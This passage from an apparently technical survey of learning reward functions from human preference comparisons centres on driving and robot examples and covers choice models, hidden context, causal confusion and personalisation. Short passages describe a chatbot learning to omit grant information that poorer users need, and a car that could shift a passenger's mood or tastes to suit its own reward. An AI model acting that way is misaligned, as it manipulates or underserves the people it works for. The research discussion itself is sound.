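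The two models agree if the results of actions are predictable and both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, so showing complete drives from the same starting point avoids the problem under those conditions. The models can disagree when the starting conditions differ. For example, suppose Alice, who cares only about speed, compares a drive at 15 m/s in traffic that allowed no more with a drive at 18 m/s on a clear road where 30 m/s was possible. She prefers the second if she judges what she experienced, but the first if she judges how well the car drove. In the latter case, a system that assumes partial return will infer that she likes to go slowly.

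#### What people did

Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Participants then compared pairs of three-move clips. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who did badly in a test of the rules or ever preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 of the 143 participants.

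Cross-entropy loss measures how well each model predicted these answers, and a lower loss is better. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so the regret model was better, but neither was good. The two models typically gave the answers people chose a probability of roughly 54% and 56%.

A more flexible model, which fitted a weight for each part of the formula to the data, had a loss of 0.55. Relative to the reward in the clip, the end point had almost the full weight that the regret model assumes, but the starting point had only about half. People seem to consider where a clip leads but only partly allow for where it began.

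The researchers also learned reward functions from these answers and tested the resulting behaviour. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal deliveries. With fewer answers, the regret model did so more often, although the difference was not significant at about 18 answers, the number closest to what one passenger might give.

The partial-return model did this well only because the researchers had added pairs to help it. With only the first 1,437 answers, it scored −12.7, while the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is random movement. None of those early pairs compared a clip in which the delivery ended early with one in which it continued. Without such comparisons, the partial-return model could not fix the reward's zero point, which determines whether an extra move counts as good or bad.

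#### What each model could learn in principle

Knox and colleagues prove that if people follow the regret model, unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips are enough to identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the person's own. The partial return model has no such guarantee. Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 0 points or a risky route that wins or loses with equal chance, where a loss is worth −10. Someone who always picks the clip with the larger partial return ranks the clips as win, safe, lose. That ranking is the same whether a win is worth 9 points or 11, but the risky route is better on average only if a win is worth more than 10.

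Under the regret model, the answers do reveal this, but only because the model assumes that people judge the decision and ignore the luck. If a win is worth 11, it predicts that they will prefer a clip in which the robot gambled and lost to one in which it played safe. Many people would probably do the opposite. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the wording of the question influences which they judge.

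#### What happens if the system picks the wrong model

To compare the two possible mistakes, researchers used the regret and partial-return models to generate separate sets of artificial answers in 100 random delivery tasks, then learned from each set with both models. Each model did best on the answers it had generated, and the regret model learning from its own answers did best overall. The worse of the two mismatches was applying the regret model to answers based on partial return.

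The researchers do not find this worrying, because people do not appear to follow partial return. But in their own data, people do not quite follow regret either. Regret is also harder to compute, because the system must recompute the best possible behaviour for every reward function it considers. The simpler model seems adequate for a car that can show whole drives from the same starting point.

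### Training people to fit the model

A designer can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to suit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this in the same delivery game.

In the first experiment, people saw either the partial return or the regret of each clip next to it, but were not told to use the number. About 40 people saw each version, and a control group saw neither. Both displays moved people's answers significantly closer to the intended model (p < 0.01), and the learned rewards generally led to good behaviour more often. The experiment only tested whether people can be influenced, since calculating these numbers requires already knowing the reward.

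The second method could work in practice. The researchers taught people to calculate either regret or partial return and to choose on that basis, with ten people in each group and 50 pairs per person. Again, both groups followed their model more closely than the control group did (p < 0.01). Training people on regret also improved the learned rewards, but training them on partial return did not, and the resulting behaviour was comparatively poor. Answers can therefore fit the assumed model better and still be less useful if that model discards information.

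The training also has to carry over to new tasks, because nobody can teach a passenger to add up rewards that the system has yet to learn. When people trained on the delivery game moved on to a spaceship game with different rewards, those trained on partial return followed their model more closely than the control group did. Those trained on regret did not, and they also reported more difficulty concentrating and following the model. The researchers suspect that the training had tired them.

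The third method changes only the wording of the question, which takes almost no effort. It moved answers towards the intended model, but the effect was significant only for particular models in particular settings.

One objection is that this changes the person to suit the software. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how the person turns their reward function into answers, and leave the function itself alone. Their experiments cannot settle whether this holds for personal tastes, because all the participants learned the game's rewards from the researchers.

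Suppose Bob really judges a car ride by its worst moment, but an instructor teaches him to add up his comfort second by second. His answers would become more consistent and fit the model better, but they would wrongly imply that he accepts one violent swerve in exchange for a slightly smoother journey. The better fit would then be a sign that the model had learned the wrong preferences, and the usual measures of fit would not show this.

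However, every way of asking affects the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers because they knew a system would learn from their answers. Some guidance only clarifies the question, such as asking passengers to judge the car's driving and disregard the traffic. That seems reasonable, but teaching people how to weigh what they feel seems much riskier. Researchers could test the effect of such teaching by letting trained and untrained passengers ride in cars that use the rewards learned from their answers, and seeing which group is happier.

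### Options the person never had

A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

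The mistake enters through the choice model. With more than two options, the chance of picking option c is

e^(β × R(c)) / (the sum of e^(β × R) over all the options available)

and a wrong list of options makes the sum wrong. Suppose a car has gentle, normal and sporty modes, but the gentle mode is hidden in a menu. A passenger who sees only the other two picks normal. Consider two candidates with β = 1: one gives the modes rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in order of increasing sportiness, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 2. With the true list of two modes, the first candidate would pick normal 73% of the time and the second 27%, so the choice is good evidence for a gentle taste. If the system believes that the passenger saw all three modes, both candidates would pick normal 24% of the time, and the system learns nothing about which of them it is serving.

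Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four small grid worlds, where a robot learned from demonstrations. The median error did not change the reward that the robot later collected. They also proved that errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from the real list of options as from the robot's list, and if the robot is as likely to leave out real options as to add imaginary ones.

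The loss of reward was greatest when the best option was on the robot's list but unavailable to the person, who also had options that the robot did not know about. The person then picks the least bad of several poor options, which may be the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot concludes that the person wants the opposite of what they do want. The average loss was 2.06 in this case, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included everything the person could do. One suggested remedy is to assume a long list of options, which makes this case rarer. In the car example, a list that was too long hid a real preference, but that is a much smaller error than learning the opposite preference.

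These results come from simulated demonstrations with randomly generated lists of options. In comparisons, the options a person considers are more likely to match the ones the system recorded, because the system itself presents them. They can still differ, for example if a passenger looks at their phone for half of drive B. The match is much less reliable when the system learns from corrections, because someone who pushes a robot arm aside may have picked the only path they could reach, not the one they liked best.

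### Answers that depend on something the system cannot see

Alice may want a fast ride on workdays and a gentle one when her daughter is in the back. If the system does not know who is in the car, her answers will look inconsistent even though she follows a clear rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use **hidden context** to mean anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward function. It can be the occasion, the instructions someone was following, or the person's identity when a system pools answers from many people.

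If the system shows all pairs equally often, a standard Bradley–Terry fit provably ranks the options by their **Borda count**, the average chance that an option beats each of the others. Borda count is also a voting rule. When a person's preferences change with their mood, the fit combines them as this rule would combine the rankings of different voters.

Elections of this kind don't account for how much better one option is than another. Suppose Alice travels alone on 80% of her trips, when the fast drive is worth 1 point more to her than the gentle one. On the other 20%, her daughter, who gets carsick, comes along, and the fast drive is worth 10 points less. On average, the fast drive is worse by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But it wins 80% of the comparisons, so the fitted model gives it the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same problem in a chatbot that advises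 students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave out this information, which the poorer minority badly needs.

The ranking can also depend on drives that nobody would choose. Suppose Alice ranks the drives as fast, gentle, jerky on 60% of trips and as gentle, jerky, fast on the other 40%. If the system asks only about the fast and gentle drives, fast wins with 60%. If the engineer adds the jerky drive, which Alice always ranks below the gentle one, the gentle drive has the highest Borda count and wins instead. It beats the fast drive 40% of the time and the jerky one always, for a count of 0.7, while the fast drive beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a count of 0.6.

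The fit does rank options by their average value if the hidden context shifts each option's value independently and by a similarly distributed amount, as ordinary random error might. It has been proved that, outside such cases, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited answers. This isn't always a disadvantage, because a method that gave full weight to extreme preferences could let a few people with very strong views decide for everyone.

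As a partial remedy, the researchers train a model to predict a range of values for each option instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something unseen affects how people judge that option. They tested this on a dataset in which half the labels reflected how helpful a chatbot's reply was and the other half how harmless. The data did not show the model which criterion each label used. From the replies alone, the model could explain 89% of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers mixed them, so the method detected the conflict between the two criteria.

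The ranges also allowed a cautious approach, which scored each reply near the bottom of its range. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The best cautious version did so for 13%, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A car could use the same approach to avoid drives that Alice sometimes hates.

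A dozen answers from one passenger are far too few to estimate a range of values for each drive. It would be easier to record the likely context, for instance by asking whether anyone else is in the car, and include it in the reward function. This works only for contexts the engineer thinks of.

### How much a small mismatch matters

No choice model is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question for demonstrations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, and found one discouraging result and one more hopeful one.

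For tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, a proof shows that for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the system infers. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour only around the exact actions in the data. Suppose a person with one particular reward function would be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to turn the wheel by an angle within a tiny interval around 10.00 degrees. The interval is so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly changes. But if the data contain a turn of 10.00 degrees, that reward function becomes by far the best explanation, and a system using the standard model will miss it.

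Hong and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to deviate at exactly the recorded points. The trick also does not carry over directly to comparisons. A comparison has only two possible answers, so a large change in probability cannot be confined to a narrow interval.

The hopeful answer requires an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Informally, raising the reward of chocolate must never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla, and the probability of each action must respond clearly enough to the reward. In that case,

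average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

where c measures how clearly behaviour responds to the reward, and the last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour. If the model's error halves, so does the limit on the squared error in the reward.

Experiments supported this more hopeful result. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning the task, and found that small errors in the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, in which the players misjudged gravity and often crashed too early. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model was moved from a near-perfect player towards an imitation of these people. However, the reward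 in this game had only one unknown number, the position of the landing pad, and the imitation combined all ten players. The condition can also fail in simple navigation tasks, and a designer who relies on the limit without checking the condition could get a very wrong reward without warning.

With pairwise comparisons, the size of the error depends heavily on which pairs are shown. Suppose a passenger does not care about speed, but a slight bias makes them pick the faster drive 55% of the time instead of 50%. If the two drives differ by only 0.1 on the speed scale, the system needs a speed weight of 2.0 to explain the answers, the same weight as the passenger in the earlier example who cared only about speed. If the drives differ by 1.0, a weight of 0.2 is enough. In this example, showing pairs with a clearer difference makes the squared error from the same bias 100 times smaller.

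## When the reward function leaves out what matters

If a passenger cares about something that the reward function does not measure, the car can learn the wrong reward even if the passenger answers every question sensibly. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights on the other features to fit answers that had a different cause.

Suppose a passenger likes speed a little but hates cabin noise. Their true reward is speed − 4 × noise, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, but the car's reward function contains only speed and the gap to the car ahead. On the roads where the passenger answers questions, noise equals speed on these scales, so their reward is −3 × speed. The car learns a speed weight of −3, although the true weight is +1, and predicts the answers as well as any model could.

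Then the car reaches a road with a new surface, where the same speed makes only a tenth of the noise:

| Road surface | True reward of a fast drive (0.9) | True reward of a slow drive (0.3) | True chance of picking the fast drive | Chance the car predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.7 | −0.9 | 14% | 14% |
| Quiet | 0.54 | 0.18 | 59% | 14% |

The car drives slowly for somebody who would now rather go fast. More questions about driving on ordinary roads would only increase its confidence in the wrong preference.

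Leaving out noise has a different effect when noise is unrelated to speed. It shrinks the learned speed weight. Suppose another passenger has a speed weight of 2 and compares drives that differ by 0.5 in speed. The faster drive has an advantage of 1 point, so the passenger would choose it 73% of the time if both drives were equally noisy. But noise adds or subtracts 3 points depending on the road surface. The passenger then chooses the faster drive 12% of the time when it is noisier and 98% of the time when it is quieter, or 55% overall if the two cases are equally common. A model without noise fits that share with a speed weight of 0.4, a fifth of the true value.

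An engineer could detect this by showing some pairs twice. If the passenger repeats their answers but the model still predicts them badly, the fault probably lies in the model rather than in careless answers. The test would miss the error for the passenger who hears more noise at higher speeds, because the model already predicts that passenger's answers well. The questions would have to include a road where speed and noise do not rise together to expose that error.

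### Similar rewards for different drivers

In their 2017 driving study, Sadigh and colleagues learned a separate reward function for each participant. Yet the rewards came out similar, and the best drives under them were almost indistinguishable, as Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. People may want much the same thing from a car, or they may differ in ways that a few hand-written features cannot express.

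To investigate, Katz and colleagues kept four hand-written features and added one that a small neural network learned separately for each person:

R = w · Φ + v × (learned feature)

Here v is the weight of the learned feature, which the network computes from the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. Training adjusts the network and the weights together to predict the person's answers.

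Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions selected for them and 75 test questions that were the same for everybody. The learned feature improved prediction accuracy on the test questions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. A second learned feature added little.

The best drives were again nearly identical with only the hand-written features, except for one participant who had often chosen drives that went backwards. They varied more with the learned feature. This suggests that the original features had hidden some real differences between participants' preferences, but the participants never judged these final drives. The network also had only 70 answers per person to train on, so some of the added variation may come from slips in those answers rather than personal taste.

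A learned feature is also limited to the information in the network's inputs. For one driver, the feature was highest just to the left of the other car, but it was no different ahead of that car than behind it, because the network received only the distance between the two cars. When the researchers added an input that showed whether the gap was growing or shrinking, a preference for being ahead appeared. The network could not have learned that a driver disliked noise, because none of its inputs measured sound.

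The questions also have to show behaviour where personal taste could matter. Selecting pairs by information gain sometimes produced a choice between repeatedly hitting another car and reversing off the road. Katz and colleagues instead took two plausible but different sets of weights and showed the best drive under each. These pairs look more like real driving, but because the drives are generated from the old features, they may still vary little in whatever those features leave out.

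### Predicting the answers for the wrong reason

The car on the quiet road had learned from something that was only correlated with the passenger's real reason. Researchers call this **causal confusion**, and it can happen even when the real reason is among the inputs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. A program trained on the game can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

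*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem systematically in three simulated robot tasks. For each task, a program with access to the true reward answered 52,326 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on the answers, checked its predictions on new pairs, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

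| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most example trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, instead of a small distance in either direction. A spoon behind the person's head gives a negative value, so it scored better than a spoon at the mouth. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast, because high speed and high reward were weakly correlated in the training data.

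The new pairs didn't expose these errors because they came from the same kinds of trajectory as the training pairs. A robot that maximises the reward can find high-scoring behaviour that no comparison covered. The learned rewards scored the robots' failures higher on average than successful behaviour, so poor training of the robots doesn't fully explain the failures.

An experiment by Tien and colleagues closely resembles the noise example. When they hid the food from the reward model but left the spoon visible, the robot's success rate at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The model had given too much weight to the spoon's position and to irrelevant arm movements. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot could do the task without that information, but the model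 needed it to learn the reward correctly.

Obvious fixes worked only in some cases. Removing irrelevant inputs helped greatly in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the confusion involved a relevant input. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but success rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched properly. Penalising the robot for straying from the training data worsened its performance.

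A practical way to detect causal confusion is to have the car plan the drive its learned reward rates highest, then ask the passenger to compare it with one they liked earlier. If they reject the new drive, the reward is wrong in a way that affects behaviour. Christiano and colleagues similarly collect repeated comparisons of the latest behaviour. For a car or an exoskeleton, this check should start in simulation, since the highest-rated behaviour could be dangerous.

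### Asking people why

A comparison shows which drive the passenger prefers but not what made the difference. A system can therefore ask for the reason as well.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* tried this in 2018 by following each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the choice. It assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

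P(feature f) ∝ e^(β × w_f × |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|)

Drives A and B from the earlier example differ by 0.6 in speed and 0.7 in the gap. If the passenger picks B and says the gap was the reason, then with β = 1, belief in the gap-only candidate rises from 33% to 66% and belief in the speed-only candidate falls to 6%. After the choice alone, these beliefs would be 51% and 15%.

Ten students trained a simulated car with 20 ordinary questions and 20 that included the follow-up. In ten new situations, they chose the drive learned with the follow-up questions 74% of the time. Part of the gain comes from collecting two answers per question instead of one. But people also seemed to compare the drives more reliably. In a pilot study, their estimated rationality coefficient was 5.65 with the follow-up and 1.6 without it. The method tends to select pairs that differ in only a few features, which may make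 them easier to judge.

In simulation, letting people answer "I don't know" to the follow-up also improved learning. Surprisingly, the benefit disappeared when the system accounted for this option when choosing questions.

However, the passenger who hates noise would not find noise on the list and might pick speed instead, which would reinforce the car's mistake. Adding "something else" to the list would take little effort, and if people often chose it, the engineer would know that a feature was missing.

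#### Reasons in the person's own words

When people explain their preferences in their own words, the engineer does not have to list the features in advance. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such reasons to prevent causal confusion. In its main test, a simulated robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task always has the same colour, so a reward model could learn the colour instead of the size.

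The method works as follows:

1. A language model turns the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a list of numbers, ψ, which serves as a direction.
2. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of the same length, φ.
3. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder. The part along ψ is (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) × ψ. If φ is (3, 4) and ψ is (1, 0), that part is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4).
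4. Training makes the part along ψ explain the choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the remainder to add the same reward to both trajectories.

If this works, size ends up in the part that explains the choice and colour in the remainder, where it cannot affect the prediction.

Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. A model trained on camera images from four tasks, without reasons, predicted 87% of choices correctly in the picking task before the swap and 53% after it. A model trained with reasons predicted 98% correctly before the swap and 96% after it. Reasons did not help with every task when the models used measurements instead of images. After the swap, accuracy at pulling the cube was 86% with reasons and 91% without.

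People may not have to explain every choice. In the picking task with measurements, accuracy after the swap was still 78% when only a quarter of the answers came with a reason, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task alone without reasons. Varying the wording did not reduce accuracy, which rose from 82% to 87% with 16 different phrasings.

All the reasons came from a program, though, and real people can be wrong about why they like something. Many participants in the driving-style study described earlier misidentified their own style. If one of them explained a choice by saying "it drives like me", that reason would steer the reward towards the wrong property. Reasons should therefore probably influence the reward without completely determining it, and the system should still check its predictions against later choices.

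A free-form reason can also show that an input is missing. If the passenger says "it was quieter" and the car has no microphone, training cannot connect the reason to the drive, but an engineer who reads the answer can add a sensor.

#### Separate choices on each criterion

Torne and colleagues also avoid a fixed list of features by collecting freeform criteria. In the toast task, people used 41 different labels for their criteria. Some labels probably meant the same thing, but an engineer would have struggled to write the full list in advance.

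In a table-setting task, robots trained only on task success learned to put the items in the right places but often dropped the plates. Adding a separate criterion for carefulness discouraged this. Separate criteria also let a policy combine them in new ways. In one simulation, the training data contained fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When the researchers requested high scores for both speed and the right peg, the robot placed the nut on the right peg faster than in any of the examples.

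The drawback is that somebody has to decide how to combine the criteria. Torne and colleagues train each policy on a fixed selection of criteria, and someone must then choose a target score for each criterion. This returns part of the problem to the user, since a passenger who asks for a fast, quiet ride has not said how much speed to give up for less noise.

### Features that matter only in some situations

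A reward function can include the right feature and still misrepresent a person's preferences if the feature's importance depends on the situation. Distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is cold. If half the questions show a hot stove, a single fixed weight will fall between the right values for hot and cold stoves. The robot will then pass too close to a hot stove and make unnecessary detours around a cold one.

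Forsey-Smerek and colleagues deal with this by adjusting each feature to the situation before weighting it. Their system shows a person two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects a feature, such as distance from the stove. A neural network learns from the answers to turn the raw distance into an adjusted value between 0 and 1. For a cold stove, every distance should give the same value. The weights then represent the person's general priorities, such as how much safety matters compared with speed, and don't have to change when the stove heats up.

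In simulations, systems that learned adjusted features needed a tenth as many preference questions to match the accuracy of those that learned the effects of context indirectly. With 5 to 10 questions, they were up to 15% more accurate. But these counts exclude the earlier training, which took 100 questions for one feature or 300 for three, so the approach is mainly useful when the robot can reuse the adjusted features for many tasks. The systems also sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant, for instance when the stove was off, because randomly chosen questions rarely covered that situation.

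Twelve people then taught the system how far a robot carrying a utensil should stay from a person, depending on how sharp the utensil was, and from a stove, depending on how hot the stove was. After 25 questions per feature, they rated the adjusted features as significantly closer to their own preferences than the raw ones. Ratings rose again at 50 questions and then levelled off. Participants rated an on-screen display of what the system had learned, not the behaviour of a real robot.

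Six of the 12 participants shared one general pattern for the distance from a person, while the other six described five different variations. For the stove, seven shared a pattern and five had their own. A standard setting would therefore suit many people but misrepresent the preferences of nearly half.

If the system already records the situation, an engineer can detect the problem by grouping the system's wrong predictions by situation. Errors that cluster around hot stoves, or around trips with a child in the car, suggest that a weight should depend on the context. Random errors should be spread more evenly.

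### Preferences that change

People's preferences can also change in response to recent events. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) gives the example of a passenger who wants the car to let another driver merge, then gets frustrated by that driver's behaviour and wants the car to speed up and overtake. A system with one fixed reward function treats the two choices as inconsistent and learns a compromise between them.

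Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, model this with several moods, each with its own weights. In the simplest version, the chance that the passenger is in mood j next is

P(mood j) ∝ e^(b_j · Φ(last stretch of driving))

where b_j is a second list of weights that says which experiences lead to that mood. To learn both lists, the system shows a short scene to set the mood and then asks the passenger to compare two continuations. The chosen one continues into a second comparison, so the system can observe how one stretch of driving affects the next choice.

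In simulations with two moods, the method recovered both sets of weights, though it took hundreds of questions. Results from ten real people gave much less support to the idea of separate moods. The participants rated drives based on the learned weights above drives based on altered ones, but the weights for the two moods were almost the same. For each person, the average reward differed by only 6 to 12% between moods.

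Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving limits how much the moods can differ, and that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. Moods may also matter less than the model assumes. An easier test would be to show people the same pair after a calm scene and after one in which another car cuts in. If their answers don't change, a fixed reward function is enough.

#### Getting used to the machine

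Slower changes are harder to separate from ordinary inconsistency. A new passenger may want a large gap to the car ahead and then accept a smaller one after a month of safe rides. The people who judged Torne and colleagues' robot also changed their criteria as it learned to fold shorts. At first they checked whether it made each fold, and later they looked at wrinkles and alignment.

A fixed reward function gives old answers as much influence as new ones. Suppose a passenger picks drive B, with the larger gap, in ten early comparisons, then gets used to the car and picks A in the next ten. With the three candidates from the earlier example, the system assigns 96% probability to the balanced candidate. That candidate implies only a slight preference between the drives, although the passenger clearly preferred B before the change and A after it.

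Giving old answers less influence would let the system adapt faster. If old answers keep their full weight, the speed-only candidate becomes more probable than the gap-only one after ten new answers. If they count half as much, it takes five. But the system then has less evidence, which is a serious problem when the passenger answers only a dozen questions.

To check whether a person's taste has changed, the system could repeat some early questions after a few weeks. One reversed answer means little, since people often contradict themselves. If most of the reversals favour smaller gaps, a change in taste is a better explanation than carelessness.

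#### When the machine changes the taste

A system may also cause the changes in preference that it measures. Suppose a car wrongly infers from a few early answers that Bob likes very gentle driving. It drives gently for months, Bob gets used to it, and faster drives begin to feel rough. His later answers then support the original inference, and the car's predictions improve. Good predictions alone therefore can't show whether Bob already preferred gentle driving or came to prefer it because of the car.

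Modelling how preferences change could make this worse if the car also plans far ahead. A car that can predict how experiences affect a passenger's mood could induce the mood with the highest expected reward. But rewards can't be meaningfully compared across moods, because each answer compares two drives within one mood and so leaves the zero point of that mood's reward unknown. An arbitrary choice of zero point could lead the car to provoke impatience. A safer design would use the mood model to interpret answers and respond to the passenger's current mood, but would not let the planner gain from changing it.

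To measure this influence directly, researchers could randomly assign new passengers to a month of gentle or brisk driving and ask both groups the same questions before and after. If the groups started out alike but each ended up preferring the style it had been given, the car's behaviour would have changed their tastes. For a single passenger, the car could occasionally offer a safe drive in a style it no longer uses, so that its early estimates don't determine everything the passenger compares.

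## Using other people's answers to learn about a new user

A dozen answers from a new passenger reveal very little about their preferences, but the car's manufacturer may already hold thousands of answers from other people. The simplest way to use them is to pool them and train one reward model for everybody. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the drawback. Suppose 51% of people prefer one reply from a chatbot and 49% prefer another. If the chatbot always gives the more popular reply, 49% of people get the reply they like less every time. If it gives each reply in proportion to its popularity, everybody gets the reply they like less about half the time.

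### Choosing after the user is known

Let z be the chance that a particular user prefers option A to option B, and let E stand for the average over all users. A system that must choose before it knows who the user is can do no better than pick the option with the higher average. A system that knows the user can pick that person's own favourite. Barreto and colleagues show that the second policy never does worse on average:

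E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

Suppose Alice would pick drive A over drive B 90% of the time and Bob would do so 20% of the time. The average is 55%, so a system that pools their answers gives both of them drive A and matches their choices 55% of the time. A system that uses each person's own preferences gives Alice drive A and Bob drive B, and matches their choices 85% of the time. If Bob would instead pick drive A 60% of the time, both systems give everyone drive A and match their choices 75% of the time. Personalising therefore improves the match only when people disagree about which option is better, not when they differ only in how strongly they prefer the same one.

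The inequality assumes that z is known for each user. In practice, the system has to estimate z from a few answers, and a bad estimate can lead to much worse predictions than pooling. A car that confused Alice with Bob would match their choices only 15% of the time.

### Shared features, personal weights

Barreto and colleagues split the reward model into a large part that everyone shares and a small part for each person:

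1. Collect comparisons from many raters and label each answer with an anonymous number for the rater.
2. Train a neural network that turns each option into a short list of numbers, which serve as features. At the same time, learn a list of weights for each rater, so that the weighted sum of the features predicts that rater's answers.
3. Freeze the network.
4. When a new user answers some questions, fit only that user's weights, by the same logistic regression that works for hand-picked features.

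The network finds the features that best account for the differences between raters, so nobody has to name them or explain a choice. The system then has to estimate perhaps 32 weights for a new user, rather than the network's roughly two billion adjustable numbers. The designer has to limit the number of features, because with too many the network could fit each rater separately and learn nothing that carries over to a new user.

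To test the method, Barreto and colleagues invented users who either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a chatbot's reply, such as length or number of adverbs, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. They gave the network only the users' answers, not the 13 properties. They then measured how well it predicted the choices of 500 users left out of training.

With 10 answers from each new user, the method predicted about 70% of their other choices. Accuracy rose with the number of raters in the training data. As users' tastes became more varied, the pooled model got worse, but the method's accuracy hardly fell if the network had at least 32 features.

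The network's training data has to identify which rater gave which answer. The researchers trained the pooled model without rater numbers, and refitting only its last layer to each new user did no better than leaving it unchanged. Training on everybody's answers at once had apparently produced features that describe the average taste and leave out the properties on which people differ.

Two large language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance at predicting a user's next answer from 10 earlier ones. That result may depend on the users' tastes, which were invented. Real people seldom care about adverbs, so whatever the models had learned about human preferences was no help.

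### More raters or more answers from each?

A developer with a fixed budget can ask a few raters many questions or many raters a few. Barreto and colleagues derive a formula that bears on this choice. Suppose m raters each answer n questions. The developer can measure a reward model's average loss on those answers, but wants to know its average loss over all possible users. With the loss scaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap between the two is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

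(g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (V_within / n + V_between))) / (3 × m), where g = ln(2 / δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies between one person's answers, averaged over people. V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. When there are many raters, the limit is close to

√(2 × g × (V_within / (m × n) + V_between / m))

The total number of answers is m × n, so collecting more answers from anyone shrinks the first term in the brackets. The second term depends only on the number of raters. Another thousand answers from Alice would not change it, because they give more information about Alice but none about how Bob differs from her.

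The table applies the full formula with V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. These values are only for illustration.

| Raters | Answers per rater | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.014 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.023 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.106 |
| 30 | Unlimited | 0.105 |

The first four rows all use 3,000 answers, yet the limit is about nine times higher with 30 raters than with 3,000. Giving the 30 raters unlimited questions barely changes that limit.

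The formula applies to one fixed reward model. When training picks the best of many possible models, the limit also grows with the variety of those models. Personalising allows a wider variety of models than pooling does, so if everyone had the same taste, personalising would only increase the amount of data needed.

The formula alone would favour one answer per rater, which would suit a pooled model. But step 2 of the shared-features method also fits weights for each rater, and one answer is almost no data for that. Something like the second or third row seems a more realistic target. Many existing robot studies are closer to the fourth row, with a dozen or two participants who each answer dozens of questions.

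### Other ways to share what people have in common

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that takes a handful of a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that represents the user's taste. The reward model takes both the behaviour and z as inputs, so they do not fit any weights when a new user arrives. One of their examples is a robot that puts dishes away in somebody's kitchen, where z would have to capture how that household arranges its cupboards.

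Training maximises

average log P(answer | z) − D(encoder's distribution, standard distribution)

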